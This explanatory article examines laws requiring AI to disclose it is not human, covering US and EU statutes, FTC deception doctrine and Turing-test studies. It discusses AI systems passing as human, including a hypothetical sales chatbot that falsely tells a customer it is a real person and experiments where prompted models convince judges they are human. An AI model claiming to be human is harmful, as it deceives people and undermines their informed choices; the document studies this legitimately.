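# Legal standards for when an AI must reveal it is not human

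## What a duty to disclose is and how such rules are built

A duty of identity disclosure is a legal obligation to tell a person that they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have imposed such duties on businesses that run customer-service chatbots, voice agents and companion chatbots, which can maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many sessions. The laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty. Some require disclosure only if an ordinary person would probably mistake the AI for a human. Others apply in particular lines of business, when the user asks, or when the user is a child, and a few apply to every conversation with a certain kind of product.

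Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, takes phone reservations himself. In November 2026 he told The Guardian about a caller that sounded very human but slightly off. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process" (Faisal, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, 2026). Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again.

Had he not asked, Strauss might have kept thinking he was speaking to the diner or someone who knew the diner, and assumed that the caller had understood the cancellation terms and would pass them on. Restaurants plan their staffing around bookings, and according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), they now have to establish whether automated callers can convey booking conditions accurately and handle later changes. InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують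 у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026) reports a related complaint about app bookings from a concierge who books tables for celebrities, that the restaurant knows nothing about the guest, who may not turn up. Plenty of restaurateurs might not care, though, because the booking is the same whoever makes it. Whether anyone mistakes the caller for a human is a separate question from whether the mistake matters, and not all disclosure laws require an answer to both.

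### The elements of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule must specify who has to disclose to whom, what triggers the duty, whose understanding counts, when and how often disclosure is required, and who enforces the rule.

The speaker is hard to identify when software acts on somebody's behalf. The Bouchon Racine call has at least two possible speakers, the company that supplies the agent and the diner who sent it. The EU's AI Act places the duty on the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. American chatbot laws more often apply to the operator, which makes the chatbot available to users and may have bought the technology from another company. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* warns companies that they can owe duties for chatbots they deploy as well as those they develop.

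Some American rules would not cover Strauss because he was the seller in his conversation. The law firm DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) says Maine's statute covers a person who uses a bot to trade with a consumer. It would probably not help a restaurateur whose caller is the customer's machine. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says providers must inform professionals as well as consumers, so a restaurateur in Paris or Dublin would qualify. Business Quarter reports that Britain's competition regulator has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to personal AI agents, but that law mainly protects the diner who uses the agent.

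When a mistaken belief triggers the duty to disclose, the law must also specify whose belief counts. American law uses the reasonable consumer, a hypothetical ordinary person. The European counterpart is an average person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Strauss, who takes calls every day, noticed something odd in the voice, but a new waiter answering in the middle of service might not have. Under a rule based on the ordinary person, neither one's impression is decisive.

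Rules differ on when notice must be given. Maine's statute does not specify when or how often, while New Jersey's requires notice at the start of the interaction. New York requires operators of companion chatbots to give notice at the start, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours while an interaction continues. Repeated notices make sense for products that people talk to all evening, but on a two-minute booking call, only a notice in the opening words is of much use.

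State attorneys general usually enforce these laws. New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and California's companion chatbot law also lets people injured by a breach sue, as Wiley Connect notes. The proof required depends largely on what triggers the duty to disclose. In Maine, a plaintiff need not show that the bot misled anyone, but California's 2018 bot law requires an intent to deceive, which DLA Piper expects will often be hard to prove.

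### Triggers

For companies, the most consequential issue in new chatbot bills is when they must disclose, in the judgement of MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The existing laws rely on a handful of triggers:

- A likely false belief: Maine requires disclosure if a bot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking that it is human.
- The setting: New Jersey requires it whenever a bot deals with people over the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate.
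- A direct question: Utah requires it when a consumer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.
- The user's vulnerability: Washington and Connecticut require companion chatbots to repeat the notice every hour for minors, against every three hours for adults.
- None: New York requires it for every user of a companion chatbot.

A conditional duty arises only if a stated fact is present, such as the user's age, a question about whether the system is human, or a likelihood that the user will mistake it for a human. An unconditional duty applies to every interaction the law covers, whatever the user believes. The distinction is not always clear, because limits on a law's coverage can have the same effect as a condition. For example, New York's law covers only systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted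 questions about feelings and keeping up talk about personal matters. That limit could be described as a condition about the setting.

In practice, these rules differ in what a business has to find out. An operator in New York can settle the matter once, when it classifies its product. A business in Maine has to judge how people perceive its bot, and one in Utah has to make sure its bot recognises a certain question during a conversation.

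Legislatures also combine triggers. Utah requires businesses to disclose AI when asked, and requires regulated occupations to disclose it prominently, even if no one asks, in higher-risk dealings such as health, financial or legal services. It also shields a business from penalties if its AI discloses what it is at the outset and throughout, so the business has good reason to disclose even when the law doesn't require it. The general American law against deceptive trade practices applies alongside these statutes. DLA Piper reads that law as requiring disclosure only where the chatbot's presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

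### From Walsh's red flag to the laws of 2026

The idea of a duty to disclose is older than the chatbots it now covers. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reproduces an early principle that robot builders should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design and should keep a robot's machine nature transparent. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, proposed a law under which designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". The other agent could also be a machine. For example, somebody who sends a bot to negotiate for a car would want it to be told whether the dealer was a bot.

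The name came from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any motor vehicle. Walsh conceded that the act restricted vehicles more than safety required, which profited the railways, and that it lasted only until 1896. But he defended its principle that the public has a right to a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology. He also accepted that a machine passing for human might do some good in interactive fiction and, more controversially, in elderly care.

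His examples include several situations that later became triggers for disclosure. When he asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could neither confirm nor deny its "existential status". He thought few adults would be fooled, but he was less sure about his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered questions through Siri, or about people with dementia. He also expected most online poker players to want to know, for fairness, if an opponent was a bot. His design rule depends on how likely people are to mistake a machine for a human, but his notice rule does not. States now disagree on whether notice should depend on that likelihood. Maine requires a business to give notice only where a mistake is likely, while New York requires notice either way.

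Walsh answered the objection that red flag laws were premature by arguing that the early years of a technology are among its most dangerous, and that society might repeal the laws once AI systems became the norm. So far, the laws have instead multiplied as the systems have become common.

The problem reached a much larger public on 8 May 2018, when Google presented Duplex, a system that telephoned hair salons and restaurants to make bookings. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that the system said "hmm" and "uh" to signal that it was still processing, and that user studies had found conversations with these hesitations more familiar and natural. They called transparency a key part of the service, but said only that Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months. Google's chief executive played a recording in which a receptionist had no idea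 that she was speaking to a machine, and critics minded this most, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected in particular to the added hesitations and the cheering audience (quoted in Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*). Two days after the presentation, Google responded that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in".

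Scientific American dismissed the fear that scammers would use Duplex, because engineers had to code it separately for each kind of situation and it could call only restaurants and hair salons. AI agents are no longer so limited. Meta's agent Muse, which reached Britain on 24 November 2026, researches purchases and makes reservations across many businesses. Google's AI now phones American firms for prices in trades such as home repair, beauty and pet care, with a national rollout in the summer of 2026, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). It begins by introducing itself as an automated system. No court or regulator ordered this disclosure, which iAfrica traces to the earlier backlash.

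The first American bot law was California's statute against online bots that deceive people in order to sell goods or sway votes. Duplex did not prompt it, because the bill entered the state senate on 5 February 2018, three months before the Duplex demonstration (Plural Policy, *SB 1001*, 2018).

Disclosure laws spread widely in 2025 and 2026. Maine's law took effect in September 2025, New York's AI companion law in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The European duty, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion laws by September 2026. All twelve laws require disclosure, and most are due to take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve for 2026 alone, so the total depends on what one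 counts. Many more laws have been proposed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

Disclosure is also ceasing to be the main focus of these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* describes a move from early statutes about notices and crisis hotlines to bills that limit how chatbots hold users' attention or handle their data. It adds that recurring notices may raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a law signed by California's governor in September 2026 makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The following month, New York enacted a ban on certain chatbot behaviour towards children.

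### Identity disclosure and the labelling of content

Rules on labelling AI-made images and text often appear in the same statutes as chatbot notices, and the two are easily confused. Labelling applies to artefacts such as pictures and recordings, which may circulate long after they are made, while identity disclosure tells people whether they are dealing with a machine in a live exchange. Article 50 requires both a chatbot notice and labelling, with machine-readable marks on synthetic output and visible or audible labels on deepfakes. New York has a separate law on "synthetic performers", digital figures in advertisements that look like human actors, which applies even when there is no conversation.

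An AI telephone agent may come under both kinds of rule, since it holds a conversation and generates speech. But Strauss would have learned nothing from a hidden mark in the audio. Walsh recognized in 2015 that the line is hard to draw, and he placed computer-written company earnings reports in a grey area of his own proposal.

### Reasons for a duty

Lawmakers and critics have defended disclosure on several grounds, which do not all favour the same trigger. One ground is informed choice. The European Commission wants people to be able to make informed decisions about dealing with an AI system, and Walsh imagined a recorded message that would let callers press 1 for a human. If the harm is a choice based on a false belief, notice matters when somebody is likely to be mistaken and would act differently if they knew. That supports a false-belief trigger. It also supports a duty to answer direct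 questions, since a person who asks has shown that the answer matters to them.

Another ground for disclosure is that people should trust a machine's words as much as their source warrants. Misplaced trust does little harm when the subject is opening hours but can do great harm when it is medication, so this reasoning suggests that the duty should depend on the setting. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent language invites people to perceive a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds, and that knowing the other party is a computer may not stop them from responding as though it had a human-like mind. If that is right, a notice can correct people's belief about what they are talking to without changing how much they trust it.

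The aim of preventing manipulation draws attention to the people most exposed to it. Walsh worried that an AI might impersonate somebody we trust, or that people might fall in love with one, and DLA Piper attributes the companion laws less to commercial deception than to other harms these conversations can cause. This aim favours triggers based on age or vulnerability, and perhaps repeated reminders, because attachment builds over many sessions. A notice alone also looks weakest for this purpose, because a lonely user can know that a companion is software and still come to depend on it. That may help explain why legislatures have begun to restrict the chatbots' behaviour directly.

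A duty to disclose based on respect for the person does not depend on such harm. The salon in the Duplex demonstration lost nothing obvious by taking the call, but the critics still thought that Google owed the receptionist the truth. *Google's Duplex should come with a caveat, says artificial intelligence expert* (2018) framed the issue as whether people have a right to know that they are talking to a machine. Such a right gives the best support for an unconditional duty, or at least for a ban on lying to anyone who asks, and it would still hold if an experiment found that disclosure changed nobody's behaviour. It gives much less support for reminding adults every three hours that they are talking to a machine when they already know.

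## How consumer law decides that a business has misled people

Consumer law prohibited misleading customers long before any legislature wrote a chatbot statute, and it applies to a shop's software as well as its staff. Federal law in the United States bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. The FTC (1983) explained what it counts as deceptive in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented, but the letter remains the standard account of the test. A business deceives consumers if:

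- it makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead;
- this would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

### What is likely to mislead

The FTC only has to show that a business was likely to deceive customers, even if it cannot find one who was deceived. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) explains that this is because the agency's job is to prevent deception rather than punish it. The FTC also does not have to prove that the business meant to deceive, but evidence of intent helps its case. In the Commission's 2005 opinion on an exercise belt, *In the Matter of Telebrands Corp., TV Savings, LLC, and Ajit Khubani*, Leibowitz called intent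 powerful evidence that consumers received the false message.

If a business states a falsehood outright, its words establish what it claimed. For implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole encounter, including the images, the layout and the kind of transaction. If the meaning is still unclear, it turns to surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony, though for most of its history it seldom did so. Preston and Richards cite a count of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973, 87.2% of which had no tangible evidence in the record except the advertising itself.

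Silence is harder to judge, because sellers have no general duty to tell buyers everything they might like to know. The FTC once declined to require nutrition information in all food advertisements because the need for it depended on what each advertisement claimed. An omission is deceptive only if the seller's other statements or the situation give people a false belief that the omission leaves uncorrected.

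The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached different results in two 1970s cases about sellers who left information out. Peacock Buick, a car dealer, sold nearly new used cars without revealing how their previous users had treated them. The Commission held that this was misleading even if the dealer had said nothing false, because some buyers paying close to list price would assume that the car had not been used in a damaging way. In Leonard Porter, the sellers offered unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and FTC staff alleged that customers believed Alaska Natives had made them. The Commission dismissed the complaint because the staff had not shown that customers believed this, and it would not infer it from the goods' appearance alone. It added that the proof need not be elaborate.

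An undisclosed chatbot poses much the same problem as the unmarked crafts, because whether it misleads customers depends on whether they assume, without being told, that a person is behind it. Design can strengthen that assumption. In its 1964 rule on cigarettes, the FTC reasoned that a product's appearance may itself create a false impression, which the seller then has to correct. That reasoning would apply to a voice agent with scripted hesitations like Duplex's.

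Silence that deceives nobody can still be unlawful if it is unfair. FTC commissioner Starek (1997) explained in a speech on children's advertising that a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC relied on unfairness when it required sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of performance, because buyers had no other way to compare products. Most sales bots that don't reveal they are software would probably not be unfair under this test, since it is hard to point to a substantial injury from not knowing.

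### The reasonable consumer

In 1963 the FTC considered an inflatable swimming aid, worn under clothing, that Heinz Kirchner had advertised as "invisible". The Commission thought it absurd to suppose that buyers would expect the inflated device to go unnoticed. It reasoned that advertisers are not liable for every outlandish misconception, such as the belief, which a few people may hold, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

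A reading can be reasonable without being the most common one. The FTC will find deception if a material practice misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, even if most people, or the more sophisticated ones, understand it correctly. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it.

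Older law protected gullible consumers more. In 1942 a federal appeals court wrote that the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", and the FTC used to ask whether a claim could deceive a "substantial number" of people. Preston and Richards attribute the newer wording, which emphasizes reasonable consumers, to a new majority on the Commission that opposed acting when a claim could deceive only a small number of people.

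It is much more reasonable to mistake a fluent, friendly agent with a first name for a human than to believe that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark. But what counts as reasonable may change, since the FTC also considers how familiar the public is with a product. As more shops use bots, customers have more reason to suspect that they are talking to one, though improvements in the bots make the suspicion harder to confirm.

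When a business aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges the practice by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Its examples are children, the elderly, and people who are terminally ill and so may be especially ready to believe in a cure. Whether the FTC treats a group as a separate audience depends on the facts of the case. The rule can also favour the seller. For example, the FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

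In Starek's examples from toy advertising, children who see a toy ballerina twirling in a commercial may reasonably conclude that she can dance by herself, and they may expect a toy helicopter to come fully assembled. By the same reasoning, a young child could reasonably believe that a talking character is a real friend. Starek also described cases against pay-per-call lines that invited children to phone cartoon characters. The FTC required each call to open with a warning that it cost money and that children without a parent's permission should hang up. It brought those cases under its power over unfair practices, and the warning covered the charge for the call, not whether the character was real.

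The FTC judges whether a business has misled people from the viewpoint of the group that the business targets or mainly affects. If a companion app advertises to teenagers, the FTC would consider what a reasonable teenager would think. For a bank's general chatbot, it would consider what an ordinary customer would think, even if some users are confused and in their eighties.

### Disclaimers that come too late or in small print

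Disclosing a bot in the terms and conditions may not protect a business. The FTC holds that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline, and that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. Much depends on whether people will take in the correction. In one case, the text of a contest advertisement cured a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter without reading the text. At Peacock Buick, by contrast, the sales contract stated that credit life insurance was optional, but the sales staff had led some buyers to ignore this.

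A seller that uses deception to make first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC applied this rule to Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose representatives had misrepresented why they were visiting people. A business whose bot poses as a person to start a conversation might therefore break the law even if the business discloses at checkout that the bot is software.

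### Materiality

The FTC presumes that some kinds of information are material, including express claims, implied claims that the seller intended to make, and anything that significantly involves health, safety or a product's cost or central characteristics. It also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. Businesses can rebut these presumptions with evidence. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may have to show that the information matters to consumers, for example with a reliable survey, credible testimony or evidence that products with the feature sell for more.

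The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, so if customers would rather deal with a person, it does not matter whether the bot would have served them better. Materiality also extends beyond the decision to buy. For example, a complaint against Volkswagen concerned inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. Someone who tells a bot about their debts because they think a sympathetic employee is listening has arguably changed their conduct in a material way, even if they never take out a loan.

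### How many people are enough

In 1967 and 1968 Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire", though it accepted that no known manufacturing method could guarantee that every tyre was free of defects. Its own survey found that 15.3% of tyre buyers took the advertisement to mean that every Firestone tyre was either free of defects or absolutely safe however they used it. Firestone pointed out that a large majority had understood something more modest. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, Edwards (1973) nevertheless wrote for a federal appeals court that it was hard to overturn the FTC's decision "if the ad thus misled 15% (or 10%) of the buying public".

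That does not make 10% a legal threshold. The court was reviewing an agency's findings, which it had to accept if the evidence supported them, and the survey figure in the case was 15.3%. The claim also concerned safety, where the FTC is strict.

Preston and Richards collected the percentages from earlier and later cases. Their figures appear below with those from Telebrands.

| Case | Share who took away the disputed claim | Result |
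|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal, pain remedy (1952) | 9% | Deceptive |
| Benrus Watch, price tickets (1964) | 14% | Deceptive |
| Firestone, tyre safety (1973) | 15.3% | Deceptive |
| Firestone, a separate allegation (1972) | 1.4% | Rejected |
| Coca-Cola, Hi-C fruit drink (1973) | 1 person in 13,000 | Rejected |
| Bristol-Myers, Dry Ban antiperspirant (1975) | 2–4% | Rejected |
| Telebrands, exercise belt (2005) | 10.5–17.3%, after subtracting a control group | Deceptive |

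The FTC has never set a minimum share of consumers who must be misled. The two commissioners who dissented in 1983 thought that 20 or 25% would generally be substantial, and that a smaller share might be enough if people could suffer physical injury or lose a lot of money. Preston and Richards noticed that the figures in successful cases had risen since the early cases, and doubted that anyone on the Commission in the 1980s wanted to endorse 9, 14 or 15%. The later Telebrands case showed that figures in this range could still be enough.

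Advertisers have objected that some people will misunderstand any message. In a study funded by the advertising industry, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 people at shopping malls two short television excerpts each, taken from commercials and programmes, and asked them true-or-false questions about the content. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Advertisers argued that if this is the natural error rate, the FTC should not blame an advertiser when only 15% of people get the wrong idea.

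Preston and Richards replied that misreading a message is different from holding a false belief about a product. If a seller labels a blue product green and a customer believes the label, the customer has read it correctly but the seller has still deceived them. Similarly, a customer can understand everything an undisclosed bot writes and still mistakenly believe that a person wrote it.

The Telebrands case shows how the FTC deals with background error. Telebrands sold the Ab Force, a belt that uses electricity to make the stomach muscles contract. Its commercials did not directly promise weight loss, but they showed slim, muscular models and reminded viewers of infomercials for rival belts. The FTC's expert, Michael Mazis, showed shoppers either the most widely shown commercial or a control version without some of the suggestive material. Of those who saw the original, 65.4% thought it claimed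 that the belt produced well-defined abdominal muscles, compared with 48.1% of the control group, a difference of 17.3 percentage points. For the claim that the belt was an effective alternative to exercise, the difference was 10.5 points.

Leibowitz, writing for a unanimous Commission, held that these net figures were sufficient. The difference for another claim, that the belt removed fat deposits, was only 3.9 points and not statistically significant. When asked an open question, without a list of claims, 22.3% of viewers mentioned a better physique or a loss of weight, fat or inches.

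The result depends heavily on the method. Mazis also included decoy questions about whether the commercial had mentioned ulcers, nausea or blood pressure. Subtracting the highest false-positive rate on these questions, instead of the control group's answers, gives a range of 34.1% to 60.4% for the share who took away the weight-loss, muscle and exercise claims.

The Commission concluded from the advertisements alone that they made the claims, and it treated the survey as confirmation. Telebrands's expert, Jacoby, criticised Mazis's method but offered no interpretation of the advertisements. Telebrands then challenged the breadth of the FTC's order in court, and Duncan (2006), in *Telebrands Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, enforced the order.

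### Fake people on dating sites

The FTC has used its deception power against businesses that invented people. In October 2014 it settled its first case against an online dating service, JDI Dating, an England-based company that ran 18 dating websites. According to the FTC, people who set up free profiles soon received messages that appeared to be from nearby members but came from computer-generated profiles, which the company called "Virtual Cupids". Users had to pay for a membership to reply. JDI agreed to pay $616,165.

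The operator of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, settled with the FTC and a group of states in December 2016. The FTC alleged that the site had used fake profiles of women to turn men into paying members. It also alleged poor data security, which a large breach had exposed the year before. The operator paid about $1.6 million.

More recent cases concern messaging apps popular with teenagers. In July 2024 NGL Labs agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims by the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors. They alleged, among other things, that its anonymous messaging app sent users computer-generated questions that appeared to come from people they knew, then charged for hints about the sender. A complaint against a similar app, Sendit, followed in September 2025.

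These cases offer only limited guidance on sales chatbots. JDI, Ashley Madison and NGL all settled, so no court ruled on the allegations after a trial. More importantly, the fake person was central to what customers were buying. A man who buys a membership to answer a message cares whether a woman sent it. If a bot helped someone choose a mattress, the FTC would have to show that the customer cared who was advising them, because they were paying only for the mattress.

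### The average consumer in Europe

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans a fixed list of practices in all circumstances. It also prohibits other practices that mislead or put undue pressure on the average consumer. According to Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), an action is misleading if its overall presentation deceives consumers, or is likely to, about certain key matters so that they make a transactional decision they would not have made otherwise. A business can also mislead by withholding material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision.

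EU consumer law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) note in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that a practice is not unfair if it would distort the behaviour only of someone less circumspect, such as a "very credulous or naïve" consumer. US law has an equivalent rule, under which selling "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people believe it was made in Denmark.

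European law has no equivalent of the American "significant minority" test. National judges use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react, and *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the Compass Banca judgment, emphasises that this test is not statistical. A seller whose claim misled 15% of customers could therefore lose in the United States but win in Europe, if the European court decided that the typical customer would have understood the claim. Hinrichs and De Hert endorse the view that claimants must show significant levels of confusion before the directive applies.

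Under the directive, if a business aims a practice at a particular group, courts judge it by the average member of that group, much as the FTC does. Article 5(3) also covers people whom the business did not target. It applies if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it, or to the product, because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the business could have foreseen this. Courts then judge the practice by the average member of that group.

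Article 5(3) protects some credulous people whom the general test excludes, provided they form a recognisable group. This could matter for companion chatbots, because a company that markets one to adults in general may still be able to foresee that people with dementia will take it for a person. But a claimant would have to identify the group, and "lonely people" might be too vague.

### Compass Banca

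Critics have long complained that real people are less careful than the average consumer. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in November 2024, in a case about the Italian bank Compass Banca. When people signed for a loan, the bank also gave them an optional insurance policy to sign, which covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority thought presenting the two together made customers believe they could not have one without the other. The authority wanted a gap of seven days between the signatures, and in 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should account for bounded rationality, the limits on how well people process information and make choices.

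The Court kept its definition but accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. A person who is only "reasonably" observant can still make predictable mistakes. The Court had already accepted similar points in narrower contexts, for example that people pay more attention to some kinds of goods than others, and that a list of ingredients may not correct a misleading picture on the packaging. Hinrichs and De Hert think the new element is the general statement that national courts can consider biases when judging whether a practice is unfair.

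In practice the judgment may not change much. A claimant cannot succeed just by showing that a bias exists. It must also be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice materially distorted the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. The Court also held that offering a loan and insurance together is not aggressive or unfair in all circumstances, though it might be misleading, a question the Court left to the Italian courts. It did not take up some scholars' idea that everyone is vulnerable in digital markets designed to find and exploit their weaknesses. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to differ over how much proof they require.

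For chatbots, the obvious candidate for a bias is the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language, which Freire and colleagues described. After Compass Banca, a court can take this tendency into account even if the customer is an ordinary, careful adult. The claimant would still need to prove that it affected a decision. It may help to look beyond psychology, because *Who is the average consumer?* points out that the Court also mentioned the borrowers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time for accepting the offer.

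### A sales chatbot under both tests

Suppose an online mattress shop has an AI sales assistant called Emma. A chat window opens, and Emma asks the customer a few questions about how they sleep before recommending a mattress. The advice is sound and the price is accurate, but nothing in the window shows that Emma is software.

If Emma never says whether it is an AI, the FTC would first have to find an implied claim or a false expectation. A first name alone is weak evidence, since plenty of well-known assistants have one. A photograph of a smiling woman, pauses for typing and an invitation to "chat with our team" would make the case much stronger. With a plain text box, the FTC would need evidence of what customers assume, as it did with the Alaskan crafts. Past cases suggest that it could be enough to show that 10 to 15% of reasonable customers believed Emma was human. If the shop specialised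 in adjustable beds for the very old, the relevant customers would be reasonable people of that age.

The FTC would then have to prove materiality, which is probably the harder part. Whether Emma is human is not a characteristic of the mattress, and no presumption of materiality clearly applies. Experiments on whether disclosure changes what people buy would be relevant evidence, and the shop's own records might be better still. If the shop had labelled Emma as an AI, seen sales fall and removed the label, it would struggle to argue that customers did not care. Without such evidence, the FTC could easily lose, which is consistent with DLA Piper's reading of federal law.

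A European court would consider whether the average consumer needed to know that Emma was a chatbot to make an informed decision, and whether they would have decided differently. A reasonably well-informed person in 2026 knows that shops use chatbots, so a judge could conclude that the typical customer would not be misled, even if many were. The photograph would help the claimant, who could argue under Compass Banca that a friendly human face lowers people's guard. The AI Act, which also uses an average-person standard, now requires a notice in many of these cases, but it places that duty on the provider. If the shop bought Emma from another company, the 2005 directive would still govern the shop's own conduct.

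Suppose a customer asks whether Emma is a real person and she says yes. In the United States this is an express false claim, so the FTC would need no survey to establish its meaning and would presume that it was material. The shop could not defend itself by showing that the language model produced the answer and that the shop never intended it. A disclosure in the terms and conditions would probably not help either. The shop's best defence would be to rebut the presumption of materiality, perhaps with evidence that customers who know that Emma is not human buy the same mattresses just as often.

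The lie would also make the European case easier, though not automatic. The directive's list of key matters includes the nature of the sales process and the identity and attributes of the trader or its agent, and a false claim to be human arguably concerns both. But European law has no American-style presumption that an express claim is material. As Hinrichs and De Hert note, the Court held in 2013 that false information counts as misleading only if it is likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The Court interprets such decisions broadly enough to include entering a shop, so following Emma's link to a product might count. The case would be easier still if Emma had said that she was a customer who slept on the mattress herself, because the directive bans falsely posing as a consumer without requiring proof that it affected a sale.

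## How well people can tell an AI from a human

Whether an undisclosed bot misleads customers is partly a question of fact, and many experiments bear on it. The most useful figure for a court or regulator is the misidentification rate, the share of people dealing with an undisclosed AI who believe it is human. It ranged from 1% of people on video calls with AI avatars to 77% of text conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Much of the variation comes from how researchers designed the experiment, what they told the AI to do, and whether people could see or hear the AI.

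### What each kind of experiment measures

Most of these experiments are based on the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with hidden parties and has to say which is the machine. Researchers now use several versions, whose scores are not interchangeable.

| Design | What the judge does | What the score measures | Score from guessing |
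|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party | Talks to one partner, who may be a human or an AI | How often judges call the AI human | 50%, but it shifts if judges favour one answer |
| Three-party | Talks to a human and an AI at the same time and picks the human | How often judges pick the AI over a real human | 50% |
| Group chat | Talks with several participants and marks the humans | How many labels, or complete answers, are right | Depends on the size and make-up of the group |
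| Transcript or recording | Reads or listens without taking part | How many answers are right | Usually 50% |
| Unsuspecting exposure | Deals with an AI without any warning | How many people notice, if anyone asks them | None |

In a two-party test, the rate at which judges call an AI human means little without the rate for real humans, because a judge who calls everybody human will also call every AI human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), 500 online participants each took part in one five-minute round. Some were the human witnesses, and the rest were judges who questioned a human, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). They called real humans human only 67% of the time, 13 points above the rate for GPT-4.

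The three-party version avoids this problem because the judge has to choose one of the two as the human. But it doesn't measure how often people mistake an AI for a human, because a judge who thinks both partners seem human, or both seem like machines, still has to choose one. If an AI wins 73% of its games, it seemed more human than the person in 73% of them. That does not mean 73% of customers would take it for a person if they met it alone.

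### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

The best-known recent experiment is described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, who first circulated their results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness.

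The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a human and one with an AI, and had up to five minutes to question both. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the AI's replies arrived after a short delay that depended on their length. The judge then said which one they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

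Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to behave. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA and GPT-4o, giving GPT-4o only the basic prompt.

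| AI witness | Picked as the human by undergraduates | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
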